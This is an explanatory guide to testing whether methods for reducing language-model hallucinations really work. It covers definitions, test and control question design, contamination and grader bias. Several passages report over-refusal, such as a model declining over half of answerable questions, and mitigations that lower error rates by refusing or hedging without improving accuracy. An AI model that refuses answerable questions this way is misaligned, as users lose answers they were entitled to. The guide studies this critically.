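# How to test whether a method for reducing hallucinations in language models works

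## What a hallucination is, and how its rate can fall without a fix

A language model is a program that writes text word by word, following probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. A hallucination is a false statement that such a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen a plausible date and not the inconsistency.

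A mitigation is any change made to reduce hallucinations, whether to the model, its prompt, the way it picks words or the system around it. The usual evidence that a mitigation works is a lower hallucination rate, which is typically the share of test questions that the model answers falsely. But this rate can fall for bad reasons. Suppose an engineer tells the chatbot to reply "I don't know" whenever a question asks for a birthday. The chatbot stops giving wrong dates for Kalai, but it also stops giving the right date for Napoleon. The rate falls even though the model has the same knowledge as before and is no better at separating its right dates from its wrong ones.

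### Which falsehoods count

Researchers use two definitions of hallucination. The wide one covers every false statement that a model offers as an answer, whether or not the model hedges it. The narrow one covers only confident errors, meaning those stated without a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the narrow one ("confident, plausible falsehoods") in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The OpenAI article uses both. It first defines a hallucination as an untrue answer that the model gives confidently, and a few lines later as any plausible but false statement.

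Whether a mitigation appears to work can depend on whether hallucination is defined widely, as any error, or narrowly, as a confident error. Suppose a mitigation puts "I believe" in front of every answer, right or wrong. The hallucination rate stays the same under the wide definition but drops to zero under the narrow one. The field has not settled on a definition. Only 35% of the papers audited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a suitably hedged error is not a hallucination. The wide definition is the safer default for evaluators because they can still record the tone of each answer separately. A study that counts only confident errors from the start lacks the data to show whether the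 mitigation removed errors or only hedged them.

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on the standard used to check it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general-knowledge questions might call it correct. The source-based sense is older, since the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and only later spread to plain factual errors. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), adds another standard, the model's own training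 data. By that standard, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

Errors about the world and contradictions of a supplied source can move in opposite directions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes methods that favour the words that would lose the most probability if the model had not seen the supplied passage. If the passage gives a wrong date, such a method may favour that date, making the answer more faithful to the passage but less true. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", an example from Liu and colleagues, therefore means little unless it specifies whether answers were checked against the world or against a source. Closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or documents, test whether its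 answers are true about the world, while summaries and questions about a given document test whether they agree with the source.

### What a mitigation can change

Surveys group the methods differently. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) groups them by stage (data, training, use), while Huang groups them by the point at which they intervene in producing an answer. For a test, it is more useful to ask what a method should change. Afterwards, the model may have more information, use its information better, detect more often that it lacks the information, or only phrase its answers differently.

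Prompting methods change the model's instructions, for example by telling it to answer only if it is sure, to reason before answering, or to give its evidence. A prompt adds no knowledge unless it contains facts. The new instructions are meant to help the model make better use of the knowledge it has or detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer, but they very easily change how it words its answers as well.

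Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into words, and steering means altering the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Both kinds of method are meant to make the model's output reflect knowledge it already contains. A decoding method called DoLa compares the prediction at the final layer with that at an earlier layer and uses the difference to choose the next word. Huang's review gives its results for one model, LLaMA-33B, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The whole gain came from informativeness, which rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. A steering method in the same review raised a smaller model's score for true and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 but made the model somewhat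 worse at predicting ordinary web text.

Training can change all four things at once, since it can add facts, reward true answers, teach a model to say "I don't know" and alter its manner. Yona and colleagues argue that, for closed-book questions with clear answers, most progress so far has come from adding facts to models, and rather little from improving their ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

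An abstention rule decides when the model should decline to answer, so it targets cases where the model doesn't notice that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple rule in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree, and otherwise the model abstains. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, all four frontier models they tried gave fewer wrong answers under this rule, but also fewer correct ones.

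Retrieval searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, which supplies facts the model may lack. Verification checks a finished draft and corrects or removes what fails the check. Outside evidence gives the verifier new information, but without it the second pass draws on the same memory as the first. Huang cites tests on reasoning problems in which second attempts without outside evidence kept the old mistakes or introduced new ones.

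### Six ways to a lower rate

Any of these methods may work as intended, but it may also lower the measured rate through a surface change, meaning a change in refusals, length, wording or fit to the test that leaves the system no better at telling true from false. The measured rate can also fall by chance.

The most obvious way to lower a model's hallucination rate without a fix is for it to refuse more questions, just as a pharmacist who answers every question with "ask your doctor" never gives wrong advice. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that in one factual task from *HalluLens*, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate when it attempted an answer, but refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

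Shorter answers work in much the same way, though less visibly. A model that states five facts instead of twenty will make fewer mistakes per answer. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six mitigations on three models that describe images. On a captioning benchmark, lower rates of invented objects tended to go with fewer mentions of objects really in the picture (a correlation of 0.73), a pattern they call "risk suppression". The models were small, and two of the six methods reduced inventions without losing real objects, so this is only a tendency. Editing can lose content too. Huang compares two editors that revised the same drafts with the same retrieved evidence. The first would win a test that measured only support by sources, because it raised that score by 12.9 points and the second raised it by 8.0, but it kept the draft's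 original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for the second.

A model's measured hallucination rate can also fall because it hedges more, even if its answers are no more accurate. This happens if the study counts only confident errors, or if the grader lets hedged answers pass. Adding "possibly" to every answer doesn't help users tell which ones need checking.

A grader, whether a person or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers), may favour a style that the mitigation happens to produce. Even an impartial marking rule can change the size of the measured gain. Huang reports that giving GPT-4 search results raised its accuracy on FreshQA, a benchmark that includes questions about changing facts, by 47.0 points under a strict rule and 31.4 under a relaxed one. The strict rule checks every claim in the answer, while the relaxed rule credits a correct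 main answer as long as the other details do not contradict it. A mitigation that only stopped the model from adding careless side remarks could therefore look good under the strict rule and useless under the relaxed one.

Many methods for reducing hallucinations need sample questions to set a threshold, choose a layer or estimate a steering direction. Of the 44 methods at the core of Huang's review, none of which changes the model's weights, 12 need this kind of calibration. If the test questions resemble the calibration questions, a good result is only weak evidence that the method will work on a new topic or another model.

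Finally, the measured error rate can fall by chance. A model whose true error rate is 30% will seldom get exactly 30 of 100 questions wrong; the count is typically off by four or five. If the same model, unchanged, answers two different sets of 100 questions, its error rate on the second set will be at least six points lower about one time in five, and many people would report a drop of that size as an improvement.

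### What counts as a genuine fix

A change is a genuine fix if it makes a system give more correct answers at the same error rate, or make fewer errors for the same number of correct answers. The error rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those the model refuses. The first half of the definition follows Yona and colleagues, who want developers to show that their method yields more useful answers than the unmodified model at a fixed error rate. Retrieval can pass this test without changing the model's own memory, because the test applies to the whole system.

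A method that makes a model refuse can pass it too, if the model refuses the right questions. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and we have two ways of making it refuse some of them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Wrong among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Refuses half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
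| Refuses 20 questions it would have got wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

Random refusal and selective refusal both halve the error rate, from 40% to 20%. In Huang's formula, the error rate equals coverage (the share of questions the model answers) multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong, so the rate alone cannot be used to distinguish the two changes. Random refusal halves coverage, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and leaves each remaining answer as unreliable as before. Selective refusal lowers coverage only to 0.8 but reduces the share of wrong answers to 0.25, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Each selective refusal marks a question the model would have answered wrongly, so users keep all 60 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 30 under random refusal.

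Real refusals fall in between. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini refused 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. If o4-mini had refused at random until it answered only 48 questions in 100, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong. The newer model's refusals look well chosen by comparison, although some of the gap may come from differences in the models' factual knowledge.

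A method that loses a few correct answers is harder to judge. Suppose the imaginary model refuses 25 questions, of which it would have got 20 wrong and 5 right. It now has 55 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Some users would gladly lose 5 correct answers to avoid 20 errors, such as when they ask how much weight a lift can carry. But the original model might do as well if it were allowed to refuse, for instance through a stricter threshold on a confidence score it already has. If it also reaches 55 correct answers with 20 errors, the new method has added nothing. Yona and colleagues say that claims of reduced hallucination often reflect a changed refusal threshold and no change in the model's underlying ability. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) suggests counting the questions that the original model answers correctly and the modified one refuses, which at least shows how many correct answers were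 lost.

### The order of a test

The first five steps below determine whether there is a fix, and the later ones identify what kind of error it removes and where it stops working.

1. Write down which falsehoods count and by what standard. Choose test questions that played no part in tuning the method, and add control questions that show whether it damages other abilities.
2. Fix the marking rules before seeing any results, and check that the grader does not reward a change of style.
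3. Put the same questions to the system with and without the mitigation, follow each answer individually, and use enough questions to rule out luck.
4. Count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.
5. Compare the two versions at the same error rate, and let the original refuse as well.
6. Sort the errors into those where the model lacks the knowledge and those where it has the knowledge and fails to use it.
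7. Look separately at errors the model makes with high certainty, since a method that relies on the model's doubts may miss them.
8. If the new answers contain more hedges, check whether the hedges fall where the model really is uncertain.
9. For long answers, count the true claims that survive as well as the false ones that disappear. Where an answer cites sources, check that they support it.

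## Choosing the test questions and the control questions

A test needs both questions on which the mitigation should change the model's behaviour and control questions on which it should not. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about birthdays gets a perfect result on a test that covers only obscure people. Control questions about famous people, such as Napoleon, would show that it also refuses questions it could answer.

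Five groups of questions cover most of what the test needs to measure. Questions about rare facts produce the errors that the method should reduce. The original model answers nearly all questions about well-known facts correctly, so these show whether the method makes the model refuse questions it could already answer. Unanswerable questions, including those with a false premise, show whether the model declines when it should. Questions about invented animals, medicines or companies also test this, because any details the model gives must be made up. Unrelated tasks such as arithmetic show whether the method has damaged other abilities.

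### Rare facts

Models err most on facts that few documents mention, and Yona and colleagues warn that tests built on common misconceptions or well-known facts can hide how bad the problem is. The usual source of questions about rare facts is SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A typical question asks which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). One person wrote each question so that it had a single answer that would not change over time, and could keep it only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second person answered the question independently, and it stayed in only if the two answers matched. In late 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and left 1.0% unanswered.

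Choosing questions because a model failed them can make the model seem to improve in a before-and-after test even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 hard questions correctly. An evaluator keeps the 500 or so it got wrong and asks them again. The unchanged model now gets about 250 right, so its error rate seems to have halved. SimpleQA is fairly safe from this problem because it used old OpenAI models to filter its questions, and Claude models, which were not part of the filtering, also scored low. But a company that builds its test set from its own chatbot's recorded mistakes will have it unless the company measures the original model again on the chosen questions.

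SimpleQA has other faults, which *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct. Many SimpleQA questions are near-copies of one another, including 119 that ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of the answers are dates. Haas and colleagues allowed only one question per source document, which cut the set from 4,326 to 3,095. They then cut it to 1,218 by removing near-duplicates, questions from websites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and surplus questions on overrepresented topics and answer types. Finally, they checked the answers against several sources and dropped some questions that every leading model got right, which left 1,000.

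Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of their 1,218 questions, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Part of the difference probably arises because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as an error, so selecting for difficulty also selects faulty questions. This is a reason to check the key after filtering for difficulty.

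Faulty answer keys also distort scores. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4, with no change to the model, as Haas and colleagues removed disputed questions and added acceptable ranges for numbers. It fell to 55.6 when they dropped the easiest questions. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

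When Haas and colleagues published their results in September 2025, no model came close to answering every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% correctly and GPT-5 50.9%, while Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% correctly and left 64.5% unanswered. These figures are now a year old, so an evaluator has to measure how much room for improvement a newer model has. The same models scored nearly perfectly once they could use tools such as web search. SimpleQA Verified therefore suits closed-book methods. It can confirm that a retrieval system finds facts that are easy to look up, but it can barely distinguish a good retrieval system from a better one.

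### Well-known facts

The control questions should be ones that the original model almost always answers correctly, and older benchmarks are a convenient source. Wei and colleagues call TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated, meaning that current models score too high on them for the results to separate good models from better ones. That makes them decent controls. Even if the questions were in the model's training data, a new refusal still shows that users have lost an answer they used to get.

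A question on a popular topic may still be too hard for this control. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book set on subjects that interest many users, with every answer supported by Wikipedia, but it kept only questions that remained difficult for models, so few of them are easy enough to use here. It is safer to ask the original model each candidate question several times and keep those it reliably gets right. The results also help later to separate facts the model doesn't know from facts it knows but fails to use. As with the rare facts, the evaluator must then measure the original model again on the chosen questions. Some of the correct answers that led to their selection were lucky, and without a new measurement, any drop in accuracy that occurs because the luck isn't repeated would be wrongly attributed to the method.

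*HalluLens* generates both easy and hard questions. For its short-answer task, a program sorts 44,754 Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty. The levels are based on how central a page is in a network of links, which is a rough guide to how often its contents appear in training data. The program picks 500 pages from each level and a random section from each page. A language model then writes a question about the section and, in a separate step, answers it from the same text. This yields 5,000 questions, and an evaluator can generate a new set for each study. In a sample that the *HalluLens* team checked, about 2.8% of the generated answers were wrong, which is close to Wei and colleagues' estimate for their hand-written set. Scores for the same model typically varied by about one percentage point over three runs.

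New refusals on easy questions are a drawback. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports an experiment in which 599 people rated correct answers, hallucinations and refusals. They liked correct answers best and refusals least, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Giving a reason for the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. This suggests that users will resent a model that refuses questions it could have answered, though it doesn't justify hallucinating.

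### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no correct answer. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" rests on a false premise, since she won two. Others leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

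*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers questions whose answer nobody knows, false premises, facts that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. It also contains answerable questions, and for part of the mathematics and science material Kirichenko and colleagues made matched pairs by copying each problem and deleting everything before the final question. For example, "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" If a mitigation makes the model decline only the shortened version, the model has become better at detecting missing information, but if the model declines both versions, it has only become more likely to decline questions in general.

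Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, and the results varied widely between datasets. The models declined almost every question in one dataset of known unknowns but almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical dataset. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better than smaller ones. More accurate models tended to decline more often on mathematics problems with missing context, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. A gain on false premises is therefore weak evidence of a gain on missing context, so this group should contain several types of question.

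The prompts for both the original and the modified model should say that the model may decline to answer, unless that sentence is itself the mitigation. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions changed their behaviour far more than altering the question did. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models also abstained more when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) described when to decline, without a significant rise in refusals of questions they should have answered. If only the modified model's prompt mentions declining, the test measures the effect of that sentence along with the effect of the method.

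A model that fails to decline an unanswerable question may still have detected the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still give one. A method that gets the model to decline in such cases could do well on unanswerable questions without teaching it any new facts.

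Invented entities are easier to produce in large numbers. *HalluLens* recombines parts of real names to make 8,000 prompts about animals, plants, bacteria and medicines that do not exist, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checks the names against databases. It adds 1,950 businesses, events and products that language models made up and whose names returned nothing in a web search. GPT-4o treated the recombined names as real 65.89% of the time, compared with 18.74% for the names that language models made up. An evaluator who uses only fanciful company names will therefore overestimate how well a model recognizes invented entities.

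The table shows the average over both kinds of invented names and the short-answer task results for 4 of the 13 models in *HalluLens*. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is useful for its pattern but not as a current ranking.

| Model | Real questions refused | Wrong among attempted answers | Correct among all questions | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 6.88% |
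| Claude-3-haiku | 63.64% | 51.30% | 17.71% | 39.75% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 42.31% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.77% | 81.19% | 17.34% | 86.36% |

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct refuses many questions and rarely accepts an invented name as real. But GPT-4o correctly answers far more of the questions about real things, all of which can be answered from Wikipedia. Suppose a mitigation turned a model that behaves like GPT-4o into one that behaves like this Llama model. A test that used only rare facts and invented names, and counted only errors, would make the mitigation look very successful, even though the model would now answer far fewer questions about real things correctly. A high refusal rate also doesn't guarantee that a model refuses the right questions. Claude-3-haiku refuses even more of the questions about real things than the Llama model does, yet still accepts 39.75% of the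 invented things.

Pairing each invented name with a real but obscure one of the same kind, such as a made-up beetle with a little-known real one, helps expose a method that merely makes the model refuse questions about any unfamiliar name. Such a method will do very well on the invented names and badly on the real ones.

### Unrelated tasks

A change aimed at one ability can damage another. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training improved accuracy on mathematics and science but reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, even in those subjects. A larger budget for reasoning raised accuracy further, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a firm answer.

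In this case, the developers aimed for accuracy, and the model became less likely to abstain. A mitigation can also reduce hallucinations but harm other abilities, as with the steering method mentioned earlier, which made a model more truthful but worse at predicting ordinary text. The control questions should therefore include tasks that the mitigation could plausibly harm. Arithmetic and programming are sensible choices for any method that alters the model's weights or activations. Summaries of a supplied passage show whether the model has begun to leave things out. Short fiction is useful too, because a method that discourages invention may make the model worse at tasks where users want invention.

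Control questions can also help explain a result. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found in *TruthfulQA* that larger models gave fewer true answers than smaller ones to questions about popular misconceptions. They checked whether the questions' odd phrasing was responsible by writing others with the same sentence structure but no misconception. The larger models did better on those, which pointed to the misconceptions as the cause. Similarly, if a mitigation improves answers to misconception questions but worsens answers to ordinary questions of the same form, the model may simply have learned to contradict whatever such questions suggest.

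### What went wrong with TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was for years the standard test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, cover popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. In 2021 the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as a true answer because it asserts nothing false, so the test also records whether each answer is informative. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

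TruthfulQA was meant to test the answers a model writes itself, but many later users asked the model to choose from a list of options instead. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the benchmark's makers, explains that this allowed a shortcut, because many of the wrong options paraphrased one another. For example, if a question about broken mirrors has four options and three of them mention bad luck in slightly different words, a model that knows nothing about mirrors can pick the odd one out.

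The benchmark's makers replaced the list with a choice between one true and one false answer. They also argued that past results were probably sound, because nearly all the models they tried did better with two options than with the longer list. Models that had been using the extra options as clues would be expected to do worse with two. This is fair evidence about models that nobody had tuned on the test, but weaker evidence about a mitigation whose developers had access to the benchmark.

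In the two-option version, a model can still do better than chance without seeing the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this difference is partly natural, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% accuracy after training on the answer options alone.

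A mitigation could greatly raise a model's score on such a test by making it favour answers that begin with "No". An experiment on the project page shows how this might happen. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on new questions where the false answer had the surface features that usually mark a true one. A classifier built on a small Llama model got only 26.7% right, far worse than guessing. When they trained it on 476 pairs chosen to remove most of the link between surface features and truth, it got 45.0% right, which is still no better than guessing but no longer systematically wrong.

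HaluEval's question-answering set and MedHallu, a medical set, both leak the answers more than TruthfulQA does. In HaluEval's set, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so length alone is enough to identify most of the hallucinated ones.

Before using any multiple-choice test of truthfulness, an evaluator should check how well a simple program scores when given only the options. Dropping the options is better still. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends letting the model write a free answer and having another model compare it with a reference answer. Several models changed places in the rankings under this method. TruthfulQA has also become too easy to be of much use. In early 2025, its makers judged that the strongest model was probably close to human performance on the two-option version.

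### Keeping tuning questions out of the test

Many methods need sample questions for tuning, and the test must not include them. Lin and colleagues made it a rule for their own baselines that nobody should use a test question to adjust a prompt or any other setting. A team can easily break this rule by accident if it looks at its test results, adjusts the method and runs the test again. It is then tuning on the test questions, even if it never trained on them.

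Splitting a set of questions at random is the usual precaution, but it isn't enough. A random split of SimpleQA puts about 60 of the Colombian municipalities in each half, so a threshold tuned on one half is tested on near-copies in the other. Four steps make the separation stronger.

1. Divide the questions by subject and by source document. If the team tunes on sport, politics and music, it should also test on subjects such as geography and medicine that played no part in the tuning.
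2. Write fresh questions after fixing the method, but about old facts. The questions must be new so that the model cannot have memorised them, and the facts must be old enough for the model to have learned them. *HalluLens* does this by generating new questions from Wikipedia.
3. Reword some of the test questions, and have a person check that each new wording still has the same answer.
4. Ask some questions in another prompt format, for instance with a different system prompt or without the sentence that invites the model to abstain.

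Fresh questions also guard against contamination, the presence of test questions and their answers in a model's training data. A new prompt or decoding method doesn't change what the model has memorized, so leaked answers help both versions, and the test may understate the gain because there are fewer errors left to remove. A mitigation that trains the model further can introduce leaked answers that help only the modified version, so the team should search its new training data for the test questions.

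If a gain disappears when the questions are reworded, the method has probably fitted the original wording, or the model has memorised the answers. If the gain survives rewording but disappears on new subjects, that suggests the method relies on something specific to the original subjects, such as a confidence threshold that suits dates but not names. The method may still be worth using on the subjects where it works, as long as claims about it are limited to those subjects. If the gain disappears in another prompt format, the original prompt probably contributed to the gain.

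However, a small difference between groups is weak evidence that the method works better on one than the other. With 500 questions in each group, errors could well fall by 10 percentage points in familiar subjects and 7 in new ones by chance, even if the method helps equally in both.

### A sample test plan

The plan below is for a closed-book method that teaches a model to abstain when its confidence is low. The team tunes the method on 500 separate questions from three subjects, then asks the original and modified models the test questions. The counts are suggestions.

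| Group | Questions | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts in the subjects used for tuning | 500 | Errors fall only as fast as correct answers |
| Rare facts in new subjects | 500 | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Rewordings of 250 questions from each of those two groups | 500 | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Well-known facts | 600 | New refusals |
| Unanswerable questions of several types, each with an answerable twin | 600 (300 pairs) | The model declines both halves of a pair |
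| Invented entities, each with a real but obscure counterpart | 600 (300 pairs) | The model declines both halves of a pair |
| Arithmetic, summaries and short fiction | 600 (200 each) | Lower scores than the original model |
| Rare, well-known and unanswerable questions in a second prompt format | 300 (100 each) | The gain depends on the format |

This comes to 4,200 questions and 8,400 answers, which is manageable if a judge model does most of the grading. 500 questions are enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 50% to 40%, since the drop is about three times the standard error even if each version gets its own set of questions. The group of well-known facts needs to be larger because the harm to look for is rarer. A model that has begun to refuse one easy question in 200 has only about a 5% chance of answering 600 of them without a refusal. If there are no refusals, the true rate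 is probably lower than one in 200.

A team with a smaller budget could skip the unrelated tasks when testing a method that changes only the prompt, though a prompt that urges caution can still make a short story worse. The team should keep the questions about well-known facts for every method. The rare facts used to test a method that adds retrieval would have to be harder to look up than those in SimpleQA Verified. Methods for long answers need different prompts, such as the 250 in *HalluLens* that call for at least a paragraph, or those in HalluHard, a benchmark for longer answers.

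## Grading answers without rewarding a change of style

After the model answers the test questions, a grader decides which answers are wrong. Every grader flags some correct answers as errors (false positives) and passes some wrong ones (misses). If a mitigation changes the style of the answers in a way that leads to fewer false positives or more misses, the measured hallucination rate falls even though the answers are no more accurate.

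### Exact match and word overlap

The simplest grader, exact match, counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. For the SimpleQA question about the Canadian series, "KVOS-TV" passes but "It was KVOS-TV, in Bellingham" fails. A mitigation that makes the model answer in fewer words would turn many such failures into passes. Some evaluators avoid this by accepting any answer that contains the reference. But then "either KVOS-TV or KING-TV" also passes, so a method that makes the model list several candidates would look like an improvement. Exact match is reliable only if both versions of the model must answer in a fixed form, such as a single number, and both keep to it equally well.

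Word-overlap measures give partial credit for shared words. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Its score, between 0 and 1, depends on how much of each text that sequence makes up. Studies often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Jimmy Carter", every answer of twelve words or more counts as a hallucination, however accurate, because the two matching words make up too little of it. The wrong answer "Jimmy Stewart" scores 0.5 and passes.

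In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much this distorts results by re-testing hallucination detectors, programs that try to spot wrong answers from signs such as the model's uncertainty. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector scored 0.852 on a set of Google search questions when ROUGE-L decided which answers were wrong, but only 0.584 when a judge model did.

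Length probably explains much of the gap. The same model's answers consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold when they were longer than about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), whether or not they were accurate. When Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences within the answers, which added no information, the score rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The gap between ROUGE-L and the judge model generally shrank when the prompt included five sample answers, perhaps because the answers then followed the format of the references. A mitigation prompt that contains short sample answers would get the same undeserved advantage.

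The distortion was uneven. On answers from a Llama model, three of the six detectors did slightly or clearly better on average under the judge model than under ROUGE-L. On a sample of 200 answers, human raters agreed far more with the judge model than with ROUGE-L. However, the sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so it exaggerates how often ROUGE-L fails.

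### Judge models

A judge model can recognize a paraphrase of the reference answer, but it still needs a definition of an error, and the reference is often too short to check everything in the answer. Suppose the question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model replies that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The extra detail is true, but the reference doesn't support it.

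*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested how judge models grade such answers. Three small models each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A human rater labelled all 900 answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail. True additions were allowed.

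Several judge models then graded the same answers under different prompts. Under a "support-only" prompt, the judge had to flag any claim the reference did not support. Under a "factual" prompt, it had to flag only contradictions and false details, and the prompt included a note that a claim missing from the reference is not necessarily wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 mini disagreed with the human rater.

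| Model that wrote the answers | Correct answers flagged, support-only prompt | Correct answers flagged, factual prompt | Wrong answers missed, support-only prompt | Wrong answers missed, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 8% | 1% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 21% | 2% | 16% |
| All three | 53% | 11% | 3% | 15% |

The factual prompt removed most of the false positives. A version only a few lines long worked almost as well, so the definition mattered more than the detailed instructions. But the judge missed more real errors, since it now had to determine whether each added detail was true.

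A more capable judge doesn't solve the problem. Under the support-only prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. Under the factual prompt, they flagged 40 and 24.

Even with the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human rater on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. A mitigation that changes the length of a model's answers can therefore change how accurately the judge grades them.

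### What happens when the extra material goes

To find out whether the extra material caused the false positives, Valjakka and colleagues took all 140 answers that two human raters had both judged free of hallucination. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shortened each answer to its core by only deleting words. For example, a long answer about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel became just the title. People who could not see the judge's verdicts checked whether each short version still gave the same final answer, and rejected two. In the remaining 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

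GPT-5 mini then graded both versions of every answer in a new run with the support-only prompt. It flagged 73 of the 138 originals (52.9%) and 32 of the short versions (23.2%). It flagged only the original in 45 pairs and only the short version in 4. Because both versions in a pair came from the same answer, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the drop.

This is good evidence that elaboration causes false positives under such a prompt, but the experiment used only one judge and did not test the factual prompt, which should penalise true additions much less. The deletions removed both words and unsupported claims, so the result doesn't show which mattered. All the answers were correct, so the experiment cannot show whether shortening also changes how many real errors a judge misses. The judge still flagged almost a quarter of the short versions, so something besides elaboration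 must also cause false positives.

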